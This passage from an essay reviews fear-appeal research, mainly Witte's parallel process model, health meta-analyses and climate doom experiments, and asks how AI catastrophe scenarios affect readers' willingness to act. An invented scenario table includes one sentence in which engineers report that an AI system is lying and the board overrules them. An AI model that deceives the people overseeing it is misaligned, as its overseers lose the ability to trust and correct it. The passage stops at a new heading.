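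The scoring has another problem when applied to AI scenarios. Witte's worked examples subtract raw scores, as the table does, but in her two studies she standardised the scores first, subtracting the group's average from each person's score and dividing by the standard deviation. The average value in any group is then zero, so roughly half the people usually come out positive and half negative, however hopeful or hopeless the group is as a whole. Her students split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. Standardised scores can show that Tom is nearer to fear control than Ruth, but not whether most readers of *AI 2027* are in fear control, which is what its critics want to know.

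Raw scores avoid this difficulty but create another. A reader with the maximum threat score of 28 can never get a positive value, because the maximum efficacy score is also 28. Yet under the model, people with enough confidence keep acting however great the threat.

### A scenario in which every countermeasure fails

Researchers can also apply the model to texts. In a dissertation on climate communication, Timothy Scharks searched newspapers and a magazine for threats and efficacy messages, and found that about half the advertisements in the study mentioned a threat. The table applies the model in the same way to six sentences from an invented AI scenario.

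| Sentence | What it would do to a reader who believed it |
|---|---|
| By spring, copies of the system are running in forty countries. | Raise susceptibility |
| Eleven months later, no human being is alive. | Raise severity |
| Congress passes a licensing law, and the companies move their training abroad. | Lower the response efficacy of national laws |
| Washington and Beijing sign a treaty that both are already breaking. | Lower the response efficacy of treaties |
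| Engineers report that the system is lying, and the board overrules them. | Lower the response efficacy of speaking up |
| Looking back, nobody could have stopped it. | Raise susceptibility and lower the response efficacy of everything |

None of the sentences is about self-efficacy. The characters are politicians, executives and engineers, so a nurse in Leeds learns nothing about what someone in that position could do. Witte says that people who get no information about efficacy fall back on past experience and existing beliefs. A nurse who once helped to save a hospital ward from closure may finish the story in a different mood from one who has never seen a campaign succeed. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025), on climate messages, likewise stresses the importance of what audiences already believe about the power of governments and groups.

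Witte defines a fear appeal as a threat plus a recommended response, and thinks that leaving out the response is a key reason risk messages go wrong. The invented scenario includes no recommended response, so by this definition it lacks the part of a fear appeal that is supposed to lead to action.

The last sentence in the table is inevitability framing, which discourages action by raising perceived susceptibility and lowering perceived response efficacy. Suppose it shifts both of Ruth's scores on each measure by one point. Her threat score rises from 21 to 23 and her efficacy score falls from 24 to 22, so her total drops from +3 to −1. In the model, this moves her from campaigning to defending herself against the message. Real readers are unlikely to switch so neatly, but the example shows why a claim that nobody could have prevented the disaster may discourage action more than another gruesome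 detail would.

The accounts of failed countermeasures are less discouraging than they look, because they explain why the measures failed. If the licensing law fails because companies move abroad, a reader may conclude that the law has to cover foreign training. If both sides secretly break a treaty, the reader may conclude that it needs inspections. Someone coding a real scenario should therefore separate explanations of why a measure failed from claims that nothing could have worked.

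Coding a text in this way doesn't show what its readers feel. Shen and Dillard cite a study of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS in which only two-thirds of the fear appeals frightened people.

For an audience already in fear control, Witte advises leaving out the threat and talking only about what people can do. That is feasible for a poster about condoms but hard for a catastrophe scenario, because the threat is its plot. An author who thinks most countermeasures would fail also can't portray them as successful without misleading readers.

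### From sunscreen to treaties

The EPPM grew out of research on actions like wearing sunscreen, which protects the wearer whatever other people do, but no one can avoid an AI catastrophe by taking personal precautions. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) notes that theories of this kind focus on individual reactions. Researchers have already borrowed from the model to study AI, but for personal dangers. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), for example, describes an AI system deciding a person's credit application.

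Witte's example of nuclear power is closer to AI catastrophe. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments assured people that their countries' reactors were safe. A poll near two French power stations found that only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity. Engineers and officials controlled most of what these people asked about.

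For dangers like this, researchers add collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. The idea comes from Albert Bandura, the psychologist who also developed self-efficacy. A person can have one belief without the other. Someone may be sure that a worldwide movement could win a treaty on AI and equally sure that joining it would make no difference. A treaty would also protect people who did nothing to bring it about, so confidence in the movement can even be a reason not to help.

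*Powerful Feelings*, a dissertation that extends the EPPM to collective action on climate change, gives some support to this distinction. People who expected others to take part in political action were no more likely to take it themselves. Action was most closely linked to believing that government climate policy would work and that one belonged to the group. Most of the experimental messages failed to change how threatened or effective people felt, so the results don't establish that either belief causes people to act. But they suggest that an AI scenario showing crowds of protesters may prompt less action than one that makes the protesters seem like people the reader knows.

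Power over AI is also very unequal. The head of a leading laboratory can delay a training run, a senator can vote for a law, and a nurse can write to the senator. Political scientists separate internal efficacy, the belief that one is competent to take part in politics, from external efficacy, the belief that the authorities will respond. The Communication Initiative describes a study that treats both as distinct from response efficacy. A nurse might be able to write a persuasive letter and think that a strict law would work, but still expect the senator's office to ignore the letter.

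In health campaigns, low perceived efficacy is often mistaken, and a good leaflet can correct it. Condoms, for example, do work, and most people can use them. But an ordinary reader who feels unable to prevent an AI catastrophe alone is right. A writer can still suggest something useful and within reach, such as joining an organisation or questioning a candidate, but has to be honest about how small each contribution is.

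Anger is harder to classify when the danger comes from other people's decisions. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as reactance, and so as fear control. She also quotes a grassroots activist who said, "I stayed in it because I got so angry." By the standards of a health campaign, this person was reacting emotionally. But protest may be one of the few ways residents can make a reactor safer, and the same goes for people who march against AI companies. A reader who is angry at the people who wrote a scenario is probably rejecting their warning, while one who is angry at the laboratories may be accepting it. Even anger at a message need not prevent action. Moussaoui and her co-authors cite a four-country study in which smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette labels were slightly more likely to try to quit.

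### Gaps in the model

Lucy Popova's 2012 review of research on the EPPM found that its concepts were well developed but that researchers measured some of them inconsistently. She concluded that none of the model's 12 formal propositions had unequivocal support and that a few had never been explicitly tested. Shen and Dillard later reported that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had found no evidence that the effect of threat depends on efficacy in the way the model predicts.

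Popova also questioned the assumption that one can add the model's components together, which is especially doubtful for AI. Suppose a reader gives 7s to two statements that laws and treaties would work, and 1s to two statements about being able to help. The efficacy total is 16, the same as for a lukewarm reader who gives all four statements a 4. But the lukewarm reader has some reason to act, while the first reader is convinced that laws and treaties would work and sees no way to contribute. Multiplying the two subtotals would separate them, giving the first reader 28 (14 × 2) and the lukewarm reader 64 (8 × 8). Many people who read about AI treaties may be in the first reader's position.

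She also raised the role of time. A person can read a vaccination leaflet and get the injection the same afternoon. Someone who read *AI 2027* in April 2025 has had to live with the warning ever since, and could easily have avoided the subject for six months before joining a campaign. A questionnaire filled in straight after reading would record only the avoidance.

The acceleration response fits none of the model's outcomes. Suppose an engineer decides that nobody can stop powerful AI and so accepts a job building it. According to the model, someone who thinks the threat is high and the recommended response is useless should react with avoidance, denial or resentment, but this engineer works on the technology instead. If the engineer hopes to make the system safer from inside, the choice resembles danger control, but Witte defines danger control as accepting the message's recommendation,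 which the engineer has rejected. If the engineer wants to be well paid in the meantime, Rogers's older theory comes closer, because it includes the rewards of continuing a dangerous behaviour. But that theory was designed for people who continue despite a warning, such as smokers, and doesn't explain why someone would start because a warning convinced them that the danger can't be stopped.

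## What experiments on frightening health messages found

Psychologists have been testing fear appeals for more than seventy years, mostly on health. In a typical experiment, one group gets a frightening message about a disease and another gets a milder message or none. The researchers then compare what the two groups think, intend or do. These experiments provide a large body of evidence on whether frightening messages make people give up, although they were not about AI.

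Individual experiments are often small and disagree with one another, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the effect size d across experiments and give more weight to the larger ones. d is positive if the frightening message moved people towards what it recommended and negative if it moved them away from it.

### Whether fear works without a remedy

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals with strong reassurance about the remedy changed behaviour most, while those with little reassurance provoked the most defensive reactions, as the EPPM predicts. But as Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) point out in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, a message could count as reassuring if it said that the remedy worked, that people could manage it, or both. The result therefore doesn't show which kind of statement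 helped.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter rules. It included only experiments that measured what people did and that varied threat and efficacy independently, which takes at least four groups, one for each combination of high or low threat with high or low efficacy. Only six studies qualified. In those six, the more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). According to Shen and Dillard, other meta-analyses had failed to find this dependence.

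Peters explained on the website Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviewers had not chosen studies rigorously enough. The team advised campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study had shown that their campaign raised efficacy. Six studies are weak support for such a firm rule. The team's main result was also that threat had no effect when efficacy was low. A campaign with no effect wastes money, but that is milder than a backfire, which leaves people worse off than if there had been no campaign.

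### No backfire on average

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, covered a much wider range of experiments. It included any that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, or with none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The data came from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average d was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.22 to 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who got the more frightening message were closer to its recommendation than the average person in the comparison group.

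Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small and said fear appeals were no panacea, but also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". The quotation comes from the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015). The average result doesn't support the doubling. The team converted between d and odds with a standard formula:

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × d)

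An effect size of d = 0.29 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7. If 20% of people would change without the frightening message, about 30% would change with it.

Some theories imply that frightening messages without reassurance will backfire, and others only that they will work less well. The team also tested these predictions. The average d was 0.43 for the 92 samples whose message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for the 154 whose message did not, so messages without reassurance were weaker but still moved people in the intended direction. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at many other features of the message, the recommended action and the audience, and found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

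That conclusion is about averages over groups of experiments, and results varied widely between experiments. In one sample of 112 people, d was −0.65, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In an experiment that encouraged people with bulimia to seek help, a frightening message had a d of 1.40 when it came with reassurance and −0.60 when it came with discouragement. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the negative one could easily be due to chance, but the contrast is what the EPPM predicts.

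Making a message more frightening seems to help only up to a point. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). The confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. This is weak evidence that making a moderately frightening AI scenario more frightening would add little.

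*How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* compares the fear that people reported in experiments with the fear that others reported in response to events such as wars and hurricanes, and finds similar levels, although ethics committees might be expected to limit how much experimenters frighten people. But frightening people doesn't guarantee that they change their behavior. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found that road safety messages greatly increased fear. In the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, the average effect of driving messages was only 0.11, small enough that it could be due to chance.

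### What people hear about the remedy

Bigsby and Albarracín examined which kind of reassurance matters. They searched for experiments up to September 2019 and kept 84 of 821 manuscripts, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. They counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average d was 0.31, close to the 0.29 that Tannenbaum's team had found. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because most of the experiments were the same.

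Coders read each message, or a description of it, and recorded what it said about the recommended action. Unlike earlier meta-analysts, they separated messages that cast doubt on the action from messages that didn't discuss whether it worked. An HIV message might say that condoms can prevent infection, or warn that people can become infected even while using them. A message to someone with bulimia might say that getting help will "be easy, don't worry", or that it will probably be hard to admit the problem to a stranger.

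| What the frightening message said about the action | Comparisons | People | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 10,254 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 8,171 | 0.18 |
| It does not work, or may not | 17 | 1,311 | 0.23 |
| You can do it | 44 | 6,336 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 104 | 12,825 | 0.31 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 575 | 0.09 |

Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action would work. The average effect was 0.17 larger for these messages. In a regression that controlled for the topic and for other statements in the message, the difference was 0.49, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.71. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

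Telling people that they were able to carry out the action made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the EPPM, which treats self-efficacy as half of what people need, but the statements may not have been convincing. The review also cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, who sorted programmes by whether they had actually strengthened people's beliefs. Programmes that made people more confident in the remedy had an effect of 0.38, compared with 0.98 for those that also made people more confident in themselves. Self-efficacy may therefore matter a great deal, even if telling people they can do something rarely increases it.

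Researchers have also seldom tested statements about ability on their own. Among the 84 manuscripts, only one, a 1987 study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, varied the two kinds of efficacy statement separately. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the effect of threat in that study as 1.42 for women who heard nothing about efficacy, 0.75 for those who heard that exercise works, and −0.11 for those who heard only that they could do it. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from 40 women, but the pattern is almost the reverse of what the theory predicts.

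The third row of the table, which covers messages that cast doubt on whether the protective action worked, is the closest to inevitability framing. These messages still had a positive average effect of 0.23, slightly higher than messages that didn't discuss whether the action worked. In the regression, the difference was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.51, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss of persuasion to a large gain. Bigsby and Albarracín say researchers need more studies before drawing any conclusion. They suggest there are so few because many researchers think it unethical to undermine people's confidence in a protective action. Only eight comparisons involved messages that cast doubt on both the action and people's ability to take it, and their average effect was 0.17.

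The 0.23 figure also doesn't prove that discouragement is harmless, because it measures the effect of adding fear. In a four-group experiment, the people who got the mild message read the same discouraging sentence as those who got the frightening one. If that sentence made both groups less willing to act by the same amount, the comparison would not show it.

A smaller analysis in the same paper avoids this problem. It used 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which everyone got the frightening message and the experimenters varied only the information about efficacy. People who got encouraging information had much stronger intentions or changed their behaviour more than those who got discouraging information or none (d = 0.79, more than twice the average effect of fear). The effect was almost as large when the encouragement was only about the remedy (0.73) as when it was also about people's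 ability to carry it out (0.81). The analysis grouped people who got discouraging information with those who got none, so it can't show whether discouraging people is worse than not mentioning efficacy. But it is good evidence that frightened people respond to being told that a remedy works.

### Two readings of the same experiments

Kok, Peters and colleagues rejected the favourable view of fear appeals in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018). They argued that confronting people with the harm their behaviour does changes that behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". If people doubt that they can cope, they react defensively. Seven commentaries followed, one of them co-written by Albarracín, so the dispute was partly between the researchers behind two of the meta-analyses.

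Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarises the central argument as the claim that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working on people who lack high self-efficacy. Malouff disagrees about how researchers can show causation and about how much self-efficacy smokers have. Smokers' self-efficacy affects how often conditions favour a fear appeal. If most smokers believe they could quit, a frightening cigarette packet reaches many people who are ready to act on it.

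Much of the disagreement is about which experiments to count. If attitudes and intentions are accepted as evidence, there are 248 samples, with a clear positive average effect. Only six studies measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, and they found an effect only when efficacy was high. Those six are better suited to testing the theory. The larger set gives a better idea of how frightening messages usually perform, but many of the changes it counts may appear only in questionnaire answers and not in behaviour.

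Both sides can also accept the average of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements. Defenders of fear appeals take it to show that fear works without reassurance. Critics can answer that an audience may already be confident before it sees the message. Most people know that seat belts work and that they can fasten one, so a frightening film about car crashes doesn't need to tell them. The average is therefore weak evidence of how fear affects people who believe that nothing will help, who are the people critics of AI doom stories worry about.

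Tannenbaum and colleagues cite the 2013 meta-analysis by Peters's team both as an example of negative effects and as support for the view that efficacy statements make fear appeals more effective. Nobody in the dispute seriously opposes telling people how to protect themselves, but they disagree about whether frightening messages without that information are less effective, useless or harmful.

### The flu vaccine test and newer research

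Three of the commentators, Roberto, Mongeau and Liu, later ran an experiment of the kind the strict rule requires. In *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* (2019), they and Hashi randomly assigned college students to read one of four messages about flu vaccination, which combined high or low threat with high or low efficacy. They asked the students about their attitudes and intentions right after reading, and about vaccination 30 days later.

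Students who read the high-threat messages thought flu was more serious and more likely to affect them, and were more afraid. Those who read the high-efficacy messages had more confidence in the vaccine and in their own ability to get it. But the effect of threat on attitudes, intentions and behaviour did not depend on efficacy. Efficacy improved attitudes and intentions while threat did not, and neither changed how many students got vaccinated.

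This result counts against the EPPM, because the messages worked as intended and the predicted pattern still didn't appear. It also counts against the idea that fear paralyses people, because students who read that flu was dangerous and got little reassurance about the vaccine were no less likely to get vaccinated than the others. The students had 30 days to decide for themselves, and other concerns may have occupied them more than the leaflet did.

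Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned people in Mexico and Chile to one of three versions of a health course: the threat alone, the threat followed by practical advice, or the advice followed by the threat. The results were similarly disappointing, as the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they intended to change their habits. The researchers had planned a study large enough to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one.

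Recent reviews have not settled the dispute. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 onwards. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions and prompted people to look for information. In the only study that measured behaviour, researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many got vaccinated.

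Two meta-analyses examine reactance, the angry form of fear control. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies and finds that language threatening people's freedom to choose raised reactance (a correlation of 0.20), but stressing losses rather than gains did not (−0.02). *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also studies controlling language in health messages, with 35 comparisons and 10,658 people. If these results carry over to AI, readers are more likely to resent a scenario for ordering them to act than for ending badly.

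### From vaccines to AI scenarios

On average, frightening health messages make people slightly more willing to act, so critics of AI catastrophe stories can't cite these experiments as proof that fear generally makes people less willing. But the experimenters recorded whether people moved towards the recommended action, not whether they despaired. A smoker who quits but then lies awake at night, convinced of dying young, counts as a success.

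Researchers also measured most outcomes on the same day. They did so in 194 of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report the timing, and waited more than two weeks in only 27. The average effect in those later measurements was still positive, at 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for those that did not, so there is no sign that fear appeals backfire after two weeks. But two weeks is short compared with the years a reader may spend expecting an AI catastrophe.

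Bigsby and Albarracín cite newer studies that followed the same people as their fear varied. In these studies, more fear went with more persuasion only up to a point. Comparisons between groups can hide this pattern, since they usually show that more fear goes with more persuasion. A message could therefore persuade the average reader while frightening some readers past that point.

The largest obstacle to applying this research to AI is that most of it concerns dangers people can usually protect themselves from. About 80% of the comparisons in the 2022 meta-analysis were about health. Messages about the environment and society, where individuals have less control, had an average effect of only 0.06. The 2015 meta-analysis found an effect of 0.24 for such topics, but it also included attitudes, which are easier to shift. Each figure comes from fewer than 15 samples.

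Some AI scenarios recommend nothing, so it isn't clear how to score their effect. A d of 0.29 measures how far people moved towards what the message recommended. If a story ends with everyone dead and doesn't suggest what readers should do, one reader may give money to a campaign for a pause in AI development and another may take a job at an AI laboratory hoping to make its systems safer. An experimenter would have to decide in advance which of these responses counted as persuasion.

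The discouraging health messages were also far less discouraging than an inevitability story. A warning that condoms sometimes fail leaves a reader with good reason to use one. Women who heard that breast self-examination was less effective at detecting cancer could still see a doctor. A scenario in which nobody could have stopped the catastrophe rules out every remedy. Even if the small average effect from the 17 comparisons in the third row of the table were precise, it would give little idea of how such a scenario would affect readers.

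Fear appeals work better when they say the remedy works, and this is the finding scenario writers can use most easily. They could explain why a treaty with inspections could hold, or how a licensing law could cover training abroad, provided they believe it. Telling readers that they have the power to change the future is less likely to help. Frightening messages also did better when they asked for something people could do once (0.43) than for something they had to keep doing (0.21). Those figures come from comparing different experiments, so the actions may have differed in other ways. Still, a writer might ask readers for one letter to a legislator before asking them to join a campaign.

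## What studies of climate doom messages found

Climate change is a better guide to AI catastrophe than flu or smoking, because nobody can avoid climate change by taking personal precautions. Climate change and AI catastrophe both depend mostly on governments and companies, and both seem remote to many people. Some writers on each subject have also told readers that nobody can now prevent disaster, as Yves Cochet did when he predicted that industrial civilisation would collapse by about 2030.

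Climate researchers have had much the same argument as AI writers. According to Troy et al., some worry that purely frightening messages make the problem look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless, while others worry that people who lose sight of the threat become complacent.

Readers could react differently to warnings about AI than to warnings about climate change because the threats differ. Climate change worsens gradually over decades, so a country that misses its target can still limit the damage. In *AI 2027*, the takeover happens within a few years and there is no second chance to prevent it. Climate campaigners can also recommend remedies that already work, such as wind power, and can say that 99% of climate scientists agree humans are the main cause. AI campaigners can't claim similar agreement about extinction. A reader of an AI scenario therefore has better grounds for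 dismissing the threat and fewer proven remedies to believe in.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, researchers told some of their 10,527 participants how strongly scientists agree about climate change. The message corrected mistaken ideas about the level of agreement (d = 0.47) but barely changed beliefs about climate change itself (d = 0.06 to 0.10) and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a "crisis" made no difference. Both versions had more effect on people who were less familiar with the message. Since most people have heard many climate warnings and few have read an AI scenario, a single AI scenario might influence its readers more than a single climate message does.

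### A frightening message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on the subject, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a comparison group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" text with pictures. It said that climate change was happening faster and would do more harm than scientists had thought. It also said that readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The table compares the people who read this text with the *Great Expectations* group.

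| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Average effect of the doom text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Ratings of four statements, from 0 to 100 | Somewhere between no clear change and a rise of 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policy | Ratings of nine policies, from 0 to 100 | Somewhere between no clear change and a rise of 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information | Yes or no to posting a climate tip on social media | A rise of 12.1%, the largest for any of the eleven |
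| Tree planting | Pages of a tedious task completed, from 0 to 8 | A fall |

Doom messages increased sharing but reduced tree planting. Vlasceanu and her co-authors think these results support both sides of the old argument about whether such messages work or backfire.

The post that people agreed to share said that giving up meat and dairy at two out of three meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this "an easy way" to fight climate change. The frightened readers therefore offered to share a remedy, which fatalists would be unlikely to do. But sharing a post takes little effort, and the researchers recorded only whether people said they were willing.

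Planting trees took more effort, because participants had to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they finished funded a real tree, and on average they completed 5.2 pages. In an article on the website Resilience, members of the team joke that if we are all doomed, one may as well buy a Hummer, stay on the couch on election day and post catastrophic memes, which they say is "pretty much what we found".

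That goes well beyond their evidence. Three other interventions also appeared to reduce tree planting: describing climate disasters close to home, inviting people to work together, and having them write a letter for a child to read in 2055. The invitation and the letter weren't gloomy, and the letter increased support for climate policy more than any other intervention. But all four interventions took a long time, and after several minutes on one task, people may have had less patience for searching through numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other interventions increased planting. The researchers also suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. Either explanation fits the data, so the result is weak evidence that doom messages make people give up.

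The doom text backfired more clearly on policy, reducing support for climate policies among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change. They already had doubts about the problem, so they were more likely rejecting the warning than despairing over it.

Critics and defenders of doom messages should not be too confident in their intuitions about the effects of these messages. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the American results. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but on tree planting neither group did better than simple rules such as assuming no effect.

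The text that Vlasceanu's team tested described terrible outcomes as possible, not unavoidable. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about frightening messages but little about hopeless ones. Researchers and critics often use "doom" for both, but a message can describe an enormous danger and a good way to prevent it, or a moderate danger that nobody can do anything about.

### Warnings with and without a solution

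Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer mixed the two in *Apocalypse Soon?*, a much-cited 2011 paper on how dire climate messages can backfire. They argued that many people need to believe the world is just and orderly. News of a disaster that will strike innocent people threatens this belief, and some people protect it by denying the disaster.

In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates rated statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve", then read an article that opened with facts from the United Nations climate panel. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and the other half with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions.

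In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that nudged them towards or away from believing in a just world. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, one group got sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail" and the other got sentences with the opposite message. Feinberg and Willer concluded that both experiments supported their theory.

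The two endings in the first experiment differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a solution. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, describe the finding more precisely than most people who cite it. Among strong believers in a just world, dire messages without a solution increased scepticism about climate change, while dire messages with a solution reduced it. On this description, the lack of a solution caused the increase, and these readers became more sceptical rather than fatalistic.

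The result may not be reliable. Splitting 97 students by article and by strong or weak belief in a just world leaves only about 24 in each group. Willer, Feinberg and their co-authors themselves called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to detect a realistic effect dependably, and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

Both men later co-wrote *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). Its five replication studies, with 3,216 people, found only limited evidence that three highly cited messaging strategies persuade people. The 2011 finding is best treated as unconfirmed.

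The team then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six of them affected more than one of the outcomes the team had chosen in advance. According to reading notes on *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, on Fabio Giglietto's website, no message reliably increased donations. The message that changed attitudes most, one about scientific consensus, reduced donations. As in the 63-country experiment, changing what people said was easier than getting them to give something up, even when the message wasn't gloomy.

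### Telling people that their efforts are useless

Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, came closer to testing hopelessness by itself. In one experiment, 436 people read the same paragraph of facts about climate change. Some then read that saving energy was easy and did a lot to cut their own emissions, while the rest read that it was difficult and made almost no difference to global emissions.

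People who read the discouraging paragraph had weaker intentions to save energy (d = 0.31) and were less inclined to see wasting it as a moral issue (d = 0.28). They were no more upset about climate change than the others, and possibly slightly less, so added distress does not explain these effects.

This experiment can't show whether the discouraging paragraph reduced intentions or the encouraging one raised them, because everyone read one or the other. The researchers also recruited about a third of the participants after analysing the results for the rest, which makes false positives more likely. They reported a correction for this, and the main results still held.

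Another experiment, with 296 participants, included a group that read only the facts. About eight days later, 221 of the participants answered questions again, and those who had read more encouraging messages reported saving more energy that week. When people from different groups were compared in pairs, ignoring ties, the one who had read the more encouraging message reported saving more in about 57% of pairs. The averages suggested that the discouraging paragraph did more harm than the encouraging one did good.

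But participants reported their own energy use, and their intentions a week later did not differ between groups, which is odd if the messages changed behaviour by changing intentions. The two experiments agree about intentions straight after reading, but the same team ran both, and a replication by other researchers would make the finding more convincing.

Neither experiment clearly changed how many government policies people supported, such as tax credits for hybrid cars or a fee on plastic bags. This may be the paper's most important result for AI. The paragraphs Salomon's participants read discussed what individuals could achieve, and a reader can decide that turning down the thermostat is futile but still want the government to act. An AI scenario in which laws and treaties also fail would be much more discouraging than those paragraphs.

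Both of Salomon's paragraphs could also be broadly true. The savings they described would noticeably reduce a household's emissions but barely change the world's. The researchers calculate that if every American household made these savings, global emissions would fall by about 2%. Someone writing about AI also chooses which comparison to make. One letter may be a noticeable share of what a senator receives about AI in a week, but it is a negligible share of what will decide how AI turns out. A writer who mentions only the second comparison makes the reader feel useless without saying anything false.

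In a pilot study with 282 people, Salomon and colleagues tried to vary fear and hopelessness separately, which a test of the EPPM requires, but the frightening version left people no more afraid than the others did. Participants were already frightened. When asked how scary climate change was, they most often answered 7 out of 7 in all three of the main studies. A scarier message could hardly have raised that score, but there was still plenty of room to change what people thought they could do.

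### Good news and complacency

Hornsey and Fielding (2016) found in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* that whether hope motivates people depends on what the good news is. In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. The researchers gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions.

The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, and it motivated them less to help cut emissions. It also did not make them feel more effective. In a separate study of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions were strongly linked to motivation and to feeling effective, which counts against the assumption that distressed people feel powerless. Hopeful emotions were linked to both much more weakly.

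Other researchers who tested optimistic messages got mixed results. In one of the eleven interventions in the 63-country experiment, participants read that there was still time to act on climate change, that countries had acted together to restore the ozone layer, and that protesters in the American Midwest had pressed five governors to build a charging network for electric vehicles. This slightly increased support for climate policy among people with moderate to high belief in climate change.

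Hornsey and Fielding's hopeful message was that emissions had stopped growing, which may have suggested that other people were already dealing with the problem. The Midwest story credited people who had made an effort. In an AI scenario, "the laboratories now take safety seriously" resembles the emissions message, and "voters forced the laboratories to accept inspections" resembles the Midwest story. Both statements are hopeful, but only the one about voters gives readers a reason to act.

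Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried to move people with a personal story. They randomly assigned American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in 2050, or a similar letter from their own child in 2050. The AI personalised the child's letter with the child's name, age, gender and location. All three texts described two futures, one with strong climate policies and one without.

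The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. Both letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 by a little over half a point, but neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies, which the parents rated from 1 to 7. The child's letter changed average support by −0.05 points (confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The child's letter raised the share who did so by 4 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to 10, so the true effect could be zero.

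Parents who read either letter thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. This would worry a scenario writer, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so the result needs confirming. They suggest that showing contrasting outcomes in one message may make the good one seem less achievable.

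Even if the letters did make parents more pessimistic, they probably reduced policy support only slightly. Each extra point of perceived likelihood was associated with 0.25 points more policy support, so a 0.42-point drop in perceived likelihood would lower support by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, assuming the relationship is causal.

The letter groups may also have differed from the report group from the start, because the researchers dropped anyone who hadn't opened both futures. If the three groups were originally about equal in size, that kept about 82% of the parents who got the report, but only 64% of those who got the stranger's letter and 59% of those who got the child's. The parents who remained in the letter groups may have been more patient or more interested in the subject than those left in the report group.

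### Fatalism in surveys

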